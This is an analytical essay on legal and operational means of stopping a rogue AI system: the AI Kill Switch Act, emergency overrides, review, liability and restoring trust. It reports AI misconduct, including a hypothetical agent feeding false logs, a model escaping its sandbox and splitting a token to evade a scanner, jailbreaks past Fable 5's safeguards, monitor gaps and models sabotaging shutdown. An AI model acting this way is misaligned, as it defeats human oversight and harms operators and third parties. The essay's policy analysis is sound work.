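The Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. It treats cutting power as the last of six steps because that step is the least precise and the most costly.

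| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
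| Force network companies to cut it off | Network and hosting companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

The scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while feeding the firm false logs. The model's developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware it runs on.

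The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the system, so it would have no duties under the bill. The original developer may be covered, but it can't stop the agent. An order would have to go to the data centre, which the bill doesn't mention. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

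Finding the right building is also hard. Serving a model to users takes far less computing than training it, so an agent might run at many more sites, which are smaller and less conspicuous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that powerful systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not stop them. If officials do find the site and cut the grid connection, the data centre may switch to its own generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. They expect the realistic route to be a court order against a private company, and consider the grid a weak backstop at best.

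The evidence about backup power is solid because it describes what data centres have already done. The legal part is a forecast, since no US government has tried this against an AI system. A judge might also act quickly in an obvious emergency. The analysis assumes that the agent can't promptly re-establish itself elsewhere, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if it can.

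### Should a government have this power?

The main argument for letting governments order a suspension is that a developer doesn't bear all the consequences of decisions about its own model. Suppose a flaw in a model could let attackers do $1 billion of damage while people investigate, and suspending the model needlessly would cost its developer $10 million and its customers $90 million. Counting everyone's losses, suspension is worthwhile if the probability of a real problem is above 9.1 per cent (100/1,100). But if the developer would have to pay for only 5 per cent of the damage and ignores its customers' losses, it would suspend the model only if the probability were above 16.7 per cent (10/60). If the probability is between these two thresholds, the developer would keep the model running when it ought to suspend it.

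But a developer can also suspend a model too readily. If it had to pay for 20 per cent of the damage, its threshold would fall to 4.8 per cent (10/210), because its customers bear most of the losses from a suspension. In this example its interests match everyone's only if it pays for exactly a tenth of the damage. Officials have skewed incentives too. They may get the blame for a disaster but not for the wards that ran short because of a needless stop, or they may protect an industry because they want it to beat its foreign rivals. President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China. An administration with that view might not use the power when it was needed.

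A second argument for written rules is that the government will act even without them. In June it had no dedicated statute, and it used another law that forced a broader stop than its concern required. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Anthropic, the target of the order, objected to it but also asked for a statutory process. Support from both makes a strong case for written rules, whatever one thinks of the particular power.

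Supporters also point to public opinion. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, and Frazier cites another in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. Neither result shows that voters want the government, rather than the company, to decide when to use that capability, which is the question on which Kennedy's and Lieu's bills disagree.

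The most serious argument against the power is that officials could abuse it. An administration could use it against a company it dislikes, and the company would have to comply before anyone had examined the evidence. The House bill offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to consult two other officials and report the reasons to Congress. But it also exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might learn little. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, which removes the danger of official abuse but does nothing about a company that refuses to use it.

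Another objection is that a central power to stop major models would attract attackers. The House bill reduces this risk by leaving the controls with each company, so an attacker who forged an order would still have to deceive the company's staff. The objection would be much stronger if officials could stop the models directly.

The power would also solve fewer problems than its supporters suggest. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why earlier steps might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has compromised the developer's controls, or people can't agree in time that control has been lost. A government order overcomes unwillingness, and it can end a disagreement by letting one official decide. It does little when a company is unable to act or its controls have been compromised. The duty to build and maintain a shutdown capability addresses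 inability directly, and it carries much less risk of abuse because it doesn't let anyone stop a system against the company's will. The capability duty is therefore the better justified half of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Governments should still have the power to give emergency orders as a backstop, but on narrower terms than the bill's. Evidence of a credible risk should justify only partial measures, such as restricting one capability or one group of accounts. A full shutdown should require an incident or a failed partial measure. The official should have to weigh the harm that stopping the system would cause, and publicly state the order's legal basis and general ground, even if the technical details stay secret. The power should cover whoever can carry out the order, including a data centre that hosts someone else's agent.

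If the Commerce Department had held such a power in June, it could have ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 running but send a wider range of requests to the weaker model until Anthropic closed the bypass. Fable 5 already diverted some requests this way. The hospital's agent, which orders gloves, might have kept working as before.

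## Review, reasons and liability after an override

Even under narrow rules, an official who restricts a model in an emergency acts before the company has had a chance to answer, as the hospital's technician does on a smaller scale at 02:10. Usually, before someone loses authority, the person who wants to withdraw it gives reasons, the holder replies, and someone who has heard both sides decides. An override skips these safeguards because a compromised agent could place another 120 orders during the discussion. They therefore have to come afterward, and they work only if the people who acted left a record to examine.

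### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to know who decided to stop the agent. If five people share one administrator account, the log shows only that one of them did. When the monitor places a hold because nobody answered an alarm, whoever approved that rule is responsible, and the hospital should record their name before it switches the rule on.

The technician should also write down the reasons at the time. A few lines are enough to cover the step taken, the evidence, a rough estimate of the probability of a compromise, and any milder step rejected. Reasons written a week later tend to match what the inquiry has since found. Reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias. About eleven in twelve of the hospital's alarms are false, so a reviewer who judged by outcomes would condemn most of the correct decisions.

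An override must also leave the logs intact. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specifies what people must preserve when they stop a system. At the hospital, the record should cover the agent's actions, the orders that each gateway accepted, and the commands the technician entered. It should be kept where neither the agent nor the technician can change it, since it could show that either was at fault.

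People affected by the override need notice so that they can protect themselves or challenge the decision. The override also needs both a review deadline and an expiry time. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the expiry time ends the suspension. Without a deadline, the person who ordered the suspension can keep renewing it without anyone else looking at the evidence.

### Notice that comes weeks late

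In August 2026 OpenAI learned of access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Unless the government had noticed the access itself, it had no reason during that time to search the portal's records, replace credentials or warn patients.

A company that has just found such an incident may have good reason to wait a little before warning another organisation, because it may not yet know which systems the intruder reached, and a mistaken warning would waste the other organisation's staff time. But it can send two messages. The first, sent within hours, needs to give only the time of the access, the system involved and a person to call. The second can follow when the company has finished its inquiry.

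The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not have solved the problem, because it requires companies to report covered incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security rather than to those affected. Companies have 15 days to report, so a report on 10 September would have been late if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August. The bill also requires notice to a system's operators and users, but only after the Secretary has issued an order. That notice need only cover the order and how it might affect them. The Australian government would have had no right to notice merely because someone had entered its portal, and neither would Hugging Face after the attack in July. A duty to warn should cover anyone whose systems the agent is known to have reached.

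The hospital has its own reason to notify suppliers of the suspension quickly, because a supplier that hasn't heard of it can often still hold the hospital to an order filled in good faith.

### The emergency revocation of a pilot's certificate

US aviation law has dealt with a very similar problem for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can revoke the pilots' certificates it issues, as an issuer can revoke an agent's credential. Section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), requires the FAA to tell the holder the charges or other reasons before it acts. The FAA must normally also let the holder answer them. It can skip the answer in an emergency, but the statute makes no such exception for the reasons.

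A pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and the appeal normally freezes the order. If the FAA advises the board that safety requires the order to take effect immediately, the order stays in force and the pilot has to surrender the certificate. The pilot then has a quick way to challenge the claim of an emergency. The statute and the board's rules, in the eCFR, the US government's online compilation of federal regulations, lay out these steps:

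1. The pilot petitions the board within 48 hours of receiving the order. A letter is enough, but the board dismisses a petition that arrives without a copy of the order.
2. The FAA has two days to reply.
3. Within five days of receiving the petition, one of the board's judges rules on whether there is an emergency. If there is none, the order is stayed, meaning that it has no effect for the time being, and the pilot can fly while the case continues.
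4. A judge hears the case itself within 30 days of the pilot's appeal, and the board must finish it within 60.

The pilot gets a ruling on the emergency about a week after the order arrives and a final decision within about ten weeks. A typical hearing lasts one or two days, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Pilots who need longer to prepare can give up the fast timetable.

Congress added the quick review in April 2000, largely because of Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, a critical article from the law's first year, recounts that FAA inspectors watched him at an air show in 1992 and reported two months later that he had flown badly and seemed frail. Doctors who examined him found him fit, but the FAA grounded him in 1993. At the time, a pilot could appeal the revocation but had no quick way to make the board review the FAA's claim of an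 emergency.

### A review that almost nobody won

In the first six months, 24 people petitioned and none obtained a stay. The board rejected six petitions on procedural grounds and refused the other 18. That alone proves little, since the FAA may have declared emergencies only in strong cases. The review process is more troubling, because the board's judges had to assume that the facts in the FAA's order were true. The chief judge, who had heard all 24 cases, was asked when he could ever grant a stay and answered that it would be "hard to think of any".

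AVweb describes an aircraft dispatcher named Baird, whose university had kept incomplete training records. When the FAA asked about them, she promptly sent certified details to show she had completed the training. The FAA didn't respond for five months, then suspended her certificate by emergency order. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the FAA's claim that nobody could prove she was qualified. In another case, the FAA acted about a year and a half after a pilot's last alleged violation. The judge reasoned that "emergency" could also describe a serious situation that wasn't urgent.

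On that reading, an authority that has had the evidence for 17 months can't justify acting before a hearing, because it has had time to hold one. Operators should likewise bar emergency overrides of an agent based on evidence they have held for longer than an ordinary inquiry would take.

The argument for the board's rule is that five days is too short to establish facts. NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), a proposal that summarises 20 public comments, quotes the board's earlier view that a pilot shouldn't use the quick review to contest the facts, because the 60-day process exists for that. The FAA agreed. Pilots' groups replied that a review that leaves out the facts is hardly a review. A transport workers' union wanted the FAA to have to show that it would probably win its case, as a party seeking a preliminary injunction must. One law firm suggested that the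 FAA should swear that it believes there is an imminent threat, and that the judge should then presume the FAA's facts to be true until the pilot showed otherwise.

According to the NBAA (2012), the trade association for business aviation, the board declined to make substantial changes. Under the current rule, the judge still starts from the FAA's version of the facts but must now also admit suitable evidence, such as sworn statements, about whether the emergency was real. The FAA's rules in the eCFR exclude some immediately effective orders from the review. Complaints have continued, and AOPA's *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB*, an opinion article from a pilots' association, accuses the FAA of letting investigations drag on and then declaring an emergency to escape a rule against stale complaints. The board can't extend the 48 hours, and the article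 adds that the FAA can serve an order over the holidays, when a pilot may struggle to find a lawyer.

The law firm's proposal is the best of these for AI agents. Much of the evidence against an agent is in logs, which a reviewer can read in a day, whereas a dispute over a pilot's health may need new medical examinations. The reviewer could start by presuming that the person who ordered the override had the facts right, and let the operator use the records to rebut this.

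### The appeal in the AI Kill Switch Act

The House bill copies the pilot procedure's timing, but a company's petition for reconsideration goes to the Secretary who issued the order rather than to a separate judge.

| | Pilot's certificate | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for a review | The person whom the immediate order affects | The company that received the order |
| Time to ask | 48 hours from receiving the order | 48 hours from the order |
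| Who decides | The NTSB, a separate agency | The Secretary who gave the order |
| Time to decide | 5 days | 5 days |
| If nobody decides in time | The statute sets no consequence | The petition counts as refused |
| The order in the meantime | In force, until the board finds that there is no emergency | In force, whatever the petition argues |
| Decision on the whole case | The board, within 60 days of the appeal | None before a court |
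| Going to court | After the board's decision | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days of the order |

Treating silence as refusal helps the company little, since the Secretary can refuse without giving a reason. If the company then goes to court, the judges have no response from the Secretary to its arguments and have to work from the original determination. The bill requires the Secretary to report that determination to Congress but sets no deadline for the report.

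The company could file for court review on the first day, since the 60 days are only a deadline and the bill doesn't require it to petition the Secretary first. Federal appeals courts can usually pause an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't take that power away. But judges may hesitate to pause an order about national security in a case's first days, when they know little about the technology.

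It would be better to send the petition to a separate body. Its members could have security clearance and technical staff, so they could see evidence the government won't publish. After the June order, access to Anthropic's models took 19 days to return fully. On the pilots' timetable, an independent ruling would have come within a week. The government could fairly object that a dangerous model might return to service if the body missed its deadline. In that case, the order could shrink to a partial restriction instead of lapsing. The bill as written has no expiry date for orders, so a full shutdown could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

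### How long a hearing can wait

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law, and property can include a licence, a job or a benefit. People usually have a right to some kind of hearing before they lose it. In three cases, the Supreme Court explained when the full hearing can come later, and how much later.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits before an evidentiary hearing. A state agency had concluded that he was no longer disabled after obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including its costs. After payments stopped, a recipient could wait more than a year for a final decision, but anyone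 who won received all the missed payments.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a penalty that could not be undone once served. A horse trained by John Barchi tested positive for a drug after a harness race in New York. State rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it. Barchi denied it, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Sixteen days after he learned of the result, the state suspended his licence for 15 days. The law set no date for a hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the expert's test gave it probable cause. But the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because Barchi was as likely as not to serve all of it before the state had to prove anything. The state owed him a hearing that began and ended "without appreciable delay".

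The Court accepted a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the agency that insures bank deposits, which suspended him without a hearing. He requested a hearing four days after he received the order, and the agency scheduled it for 19 days later, but he sued before that date. By law the agency had 30 days to hold the hearing and 60 more to decide, and the Court unanimously held that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. It considered how much the delay harms the suspended person, what justifies the delay, and how likely the suspension is to be a mistake. The grand jury was independent and had found probable cause, so a mistake was unlikely. The Court also thought the banker had an interest in a decision that wasn't rushed.

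The Court later extended this line of cases to public employees. In *Gilbert v. Homar*, it held that a state could suspend a tenured employee without pay before giving him notice and a hearing.

The answer to the third question is very different for an alarm about the purchasing agent. The technician has no expert test result and no indictment, only an 8.7 per cent chance that the alarm is real, so a suspension on that basis is usually a mistake. The hospital would lose supplies within hours, which a later ruling can't replace, and a full check takes only one hour. Weak evidence can justify a quick suspension, but the answers to all three questions favour a review within hours, while the suspension can still be shortened.

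### Whose claim is it?

Due process limits governments, so it wouldn't normally bind a supplier that refuses the hospital's agent or a company that issues the agent's credential. It can bind a body with close ties to the state. In the *NYRA vs Baffert ruling* (2021), a federal judge stopped the New York Racing Association from enforcing its suspension of a horse trainer while his lawsuit went on. The association is a corporation, but it has to follow due process when it shuts licensed people out of its racecourses. Between ordinary businesses, the right to reasons and a review has to come from a contract.

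When someone outside the hospital suspends its agent, the claim belongs to the hospital, because it runs the agent and loses the use of it. When the hospital suspends its own agent, the suppliers whose orders it cancels and the wards that run short may have a complaint. Suppliers can rely on their contracts, but the wards are part of the hospital and can't sue it, so they depend on an internal procedure.

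The people who depend on a model have the weakest position. Under the House bill, the developer can challenge an order, but a hospital whose agent runs on the model can only receive notice of it. The hospital knows things the developer and the Secretary do not, such as which drugs it would run out of by evening. The bill could let such users submit evidence without giving each a separate appeal, since separate appeals might overwhelm the reviewer with thousands of cases.

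The agent itself has no claim under current law. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering agents as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person. It also cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If an operator can't transfer its duties to its software, it would be odd for the software to have a right not to be switched off.

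There are two serious arguments for letting an agent contest its own suspension. The first is that if some AI systems had experiences or interests, stopping one could wrong it. Nobody has established this for present systems, and a suspension that preserves the agent's identity and records would do it less harm than deletion. The second is that an agent might have less reason to resist shutdown if it could object through a proper channel and sometimes succeed. In some experiments, models have sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut them down. Whether such a channel would reduce resistance is untested, and a compromised agent could use it to argue for its attacker. The hospital can get most of the benefit by giving the reviewer the agent's account of its orders as evidence, without letting the agent delay the suspension.

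### Paying for both mistakes

Perez argues that the law has to assign responsibility when a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be wrong. A rule that deals with only one kind of mistake will push people towards the other.

Suppose the hospital disciplines staff for needless suspensions but tends to blame attackers for successful attacks. The technician then feels the full $30,000 cost of a needless suspension but only a tenth of the $600,000 loss from waiting. The right threshold for suspending the agent is a 4.8 per cent probability of a compromise, but the technician will wait until the probability is above 33 per cent (30,000/90,000), so an ordinary alarm would never be enough. If the hospital reverses the weights, so that the technician feels a tenth of the cost of a needless suspension and the full loss from waiting, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent (3,000/603,000), and the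 technician will suspend the agent on almost any suspicion.

Courts can already hold an operator responsible for failing to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues, from Australian, English, Canadian and American law, that an operator can't excuse itself by pointing out that its agent behaved unpredictably. Liability depends on whether the operator could have foreseen that kind of harm, and published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make it foreseeable. A responsible director therefore couldn't approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. On this view, the hospital may have made its mistake months before 02:10, when it deployed the agent without a tested way to stop it, and a technician's good judgment that night would not cure that mistake.

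California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may test part of this argument. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The complaint covers several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face.

It is also unsettled whether operators should pay for harm by their agents even if they took every reasonable precaution, a rule known as strict liability. Strict liability would give the hospital a strong reason to watch its agent. But if the hospital had to pay for every harmful order and not for the trouble its suspensions cause suppliers, it would suspend the agent too often.

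Liability for needless suspensions is harder to design, because most of them involve no fault. A supplier that loses a sale to a false alarm would get nothing under a rule that required it to prove carelessness. The hospital could instead promise in its contracts to pay a supplier's direct costs whenever it cancels or holds a genuine order, whether or not anyone was at fault. This is affordable if the hospital uses the hold on new payments as its usual response. Its monitor would raise about 88 false alarms a year, and the resulting holds would cost about $440,000 at $5,000 each. Holding payments after the eight or so real alarms would save about $4 million.

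### Does immunity invite carelessness?

A person who fears a lawsuit or a reprimand may leave a dangerous agent running. The usual remedy is immunity for anyone who stops a system in good faith. Immunity reduces hesitation, but it also gives people less reason to avoid needless stops. For example, a technician with complete immunity might in good faith suspend the agent at 02:10 without first phoning the buyer, which would cost the hospital about $23,000 on average.

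Immunity should therefore depend on conduct that a reviewer can check. The technician would be safe from discipline after recording the evidence, choosing a step from the hospital's list, preserving the logs and reporting the decision within the hour. Someone who does all this has done the job properly, even if the decision was wrong. The protection should not extend to the hospital, which chose the monitor, wrote the list and set the number of night staff. If the hospital were immune too, nobody with the power to reduce false alarms would have a financial reason to do so.

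Outsiders need narrower protection, because a competitor could invoke good faith to shut out a rival's agent. A supplier that refuses a suspicious order should be protected from liability for the short time it takes to check with the hospital. If it keeps refusing after the hospital has shown that the agent is sound, it should be liable like anyone else who breaks a contract.

The House bill has no immunity clause. A developer that shut down a model under an order would probably have a good defence if the hospital sued it, since it was obeying the law. A developer that acted a day earlier on its own evidence, before any order, might not have that defence. The bill could give a cautious company a reason to wait for the Secretary's order. Shielding developers from liability for early, documented and partial restrictions would remove that reason.

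### A timetable for the purchasing agent

Suppose the technician places the hold at 02:11 and the agent then splits a held payment into smaller ones. The split raises the probability of a compromise to about 32 per cent, which is enough to justify a full suspension.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:11 | Technician | Places the hold, records the evidence and calls the bank about the 12 orders |
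| 02:20 | Technician | Suspends the agent, records why the hold was not enough and copies the logs to the protected store |
| 02:30 | Technician | Notifies suppliers, the wards' night managers, the pharmacy and the logistics firm, and names a contact |
| 06:20 | Head of procurement | Confirms the suspension with written reasons, or it falls back to the hold |
| 10:20 | Internal auditor | Reads the logs, hears from procurement and any ward or supplier, and decides whether the evidence still justifies the suspension |
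| Within 48 hours of notice | Wards and suppliers | Can claim their costs or dispute the decision |
| 5 days after a claim | Internal auditor | Decides it with reasons |
| Day 30 | Internal auditor | Reports on the override, and on every alarm that month after which nobody stopped the agent |

The auditor should belong to neither security nor procurement, because both departments have a stake in the outcome. The auditor starts by presuming that the technician recorded the facts correctly, but anyone affected can use the logs to rebut them. If the auditor hasn't decided by 10:20, the suspension again reverts to the hold, so a delay doesn't leave the wards without their agent or let it pay strangers. If the one-hour check settles the matter at 03:20, the later confirmations are unnecessary, but the claims and the report still go ahead.

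The table includes the last row because a failure to act produces no order to appeal. If the technician dismissed ten alarms in a year, on average about one would have been real, and someone would have to review the dismissals to find it.

Suppose the buyer wakes at seven and confirms that procurement approved the new supplier the previous afternoon. The suspension was unnecessary, but the technician had good evidence for it and should face no discipline. The hospital pays the new supplier for the delay. The auditor then asks procurement why it didn't update its records, and asks the people who set up the monitor why it raised no alarm until $60,000 had gone to an account the hospital had never paid before.

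## Giving trust back

If the buyer who wakes at seven confirms that the new supplier is genuine, the hospital can switch its purchasing agent back on that morning. But suppose the inquiry finds that the agent followed an attacker's instructions hidden in an emailed invoice it read shortly after two. The auditor upholds the suspension, but that establishes only that the technician had good reason to stop the agent. Someone still has to decide whether the agent is fit to work again and how much authority it should have.

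Without a rule for switching the agent back on, it may stay off by neglect. The person who could do so risks blame if it causes another loss, but not for the overtime buyers work while it is off. Commercial pressure can have the opposite effect, because a company that loses revenue every day its agent is off may accept the first explanation that lets it restart. An expiry date forces someone to review the case, but the passing of thirty days is no evidence that an attacker has gone.

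Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume, and none settles who may authorise a return or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no conditions for resumption, but a failed Californian bill on companion chatbots did. If a user expressed a suicidal crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stay silent until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The moderator could have been an employee of the company that ran the chatbot. Perez proposes that every emergency order state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that they are met.

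### What the restorer has to find out

Whoever restores the agent's trust status needs to know what caused the harmful orders, whether a fix removes that cause, what else the agent did, and which of its copies, credentials and sub-agents remain.

An investigator has to trace more than permissions to find the cause. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from the provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. The hospital's delegation graph would show nothing wrong, because procurement had authorised the agent to buy. Only the provenance graph would lead back to the invoice. An investigator who checked only the credentials could return the agent to work with the attacker's text still in its memory.

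A fix can also exist without protecting anyone. Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, had a flaw in its source code that let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that someone corrected the root cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but that no new version came out at the time. Anyone using the released version remained exposed. The hospital should therefore test its new invoice filter on the agent it is about to restart.

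Actions the agent took before its suspension can still cause harm after it is repaired. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that was told to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it. At the hospital, the agent may have changed an established supplier's bank details before the suspension, in which case even a perfectly repaired agent would pay the attacker.

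It is hard to prove that no copies remain. The US Federal Trade Commission once ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. The agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Perez points out that an outsider can't easily check, because people can copy a model quickly. The hospital is better placed because it can replace its agent's credential, and a copy can't buy from a supplier that refuses the old one. This protects the hospital more reliably than searching for copies.

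Restoring the agent can also reactivate sub-agents and orders that nobody has reviewed. If suppliers check authority by tracing delegations back to a trusted source, as in the VERA method, reinstating procurement's delegation to the purchasing agent could simultaneously restore the authority of the price and transport agents below it. Queued orders could also go through. The hospital should issue a new version of the authority, so that old orders stay blocked and each sub-agent needs a new delegation.

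### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators require evidence before they let a grounded aircraft fly again. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The design flaw involved flight-control software and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so replacing a part would not have been enough.

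The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, about twenty months later. Its directive listed the corrective work and required operators to complete it on every aircraft "before further flight", so clearing the aircraft model did not by itself clear any particular aircraft to fly.

Perez notes that the FAA's order set no date for the fleet's return and didn't make the return wait for the end of the accident investigation. The same was true when the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Whoever restores trust in an agent therefore has to understand the cause well enough to test the fix, but doesn't need a full explanation of what happened. For example, the hospital can restart its agent before the police identify the attacker.

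Evidence about an agent goes out of date sooner than evidence about an aircraft. The operator may replace the agent's model next month, and even an unchanged agent may respond differently to the same invoice each time. The hospital should repeat its tests after every significant change.

### How Fable 5 came back

The return of Anthropic's Fable 5 followed a similar course, although no statute required it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued its directive after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found prompts that got past the safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

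Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers considered both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

Access then returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. The less protected model came back first, but its users were a small group that Anthropic and the government knew, whereas anyone could use Fable 5.

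The classifier is good evidence that Anthropic closed the reported hole, but weaker evidence about variations that nobody tried. Even a small failure rate matters if attackers can keep trying. If the classifier blocked exactly 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

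Anthropic also tested its claim that other public models were just as capable. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the CAISI finding it reports is about the strength of the safeguards, not the comparison with other models.

The government hasn't published its directive, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever stated what would bring the models back. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of such bypasses. The scale has four criteria:

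- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

Anthropic proposes the scale for deciding how to respond to a new bypass, but it could also guide decisions about restoring trust. A repair that moved a bypass from the top of the scale to the bottom would be a reason to restore access. The AI companies would be rating their own products, so someone else should check the ratings.

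### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI made every decision about its own long-running model itself. A few staff used the model, which can work unattended for very long periods, under monitoring until it did things that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered, such as the GitHub posting. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran, and it wrote openly that it was doing so to get round the scanner.

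OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. Leaving that decision to the user is a weak point, since the user is usually the person who wants the task finished.

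Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. This was the right kind of test, but the company gives no figures, and it acknowledges that the model doesn't always attempt the same misconduct in a replay. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines, which a hospital would be unlikely to consider minor.

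OpenAI restored only limited internal access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. One day after that report, it disclosed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been running with reduced safeguards, so the attack doesn't show that the new monitor failed. But evidence that justifies restoring access in one setting may be of little use in judging another.

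OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training its most advanced models. It had paused the training in September after one of the models gained limited internet access. It then moved the work into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what these agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, resumed training on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October.

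The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Such fixes need to be verified before any return of trust that relies on monitoring, because a monitor can't detect actions that agents hide from it.

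### The old identity or a new one

The hospital can bring its agent back under the old identity or register it under a new one. The choice affects how suppliers treat the agent and how easily an investigator can later connect its actions to the people responsible.

| How the agent returns | Reputation | Tracing responsibility | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old identity and old credential | Returns in full | One continuous record | Anyone who copied the credential regains access too |
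| Old identity, new credential | Returns in full | One continuous record, if it shows the suspension | Partners may trust the agent more than they should |
| New identity with no record | Starts from nothing | Investigators have to find the connection themselves | The operator can shed a bad history |
| New identity linked to the old one | Others can weigh the old record | The record continues through the link | The link may be missing or false |

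Suspension loses much of its force if a suspended agent can easily return under a new identity with no record. Suppliers would check a stranger carefully, but an operator could register the same dangerous agent under another name that afternoon. A new identity also punishes an operator whose agent was sound, because the agent loses its good record along with the bad one. Surapani and colleagues require that every consequential action be traceable to a human with authority over it, so a new identity should name both its operator and its predecessor.

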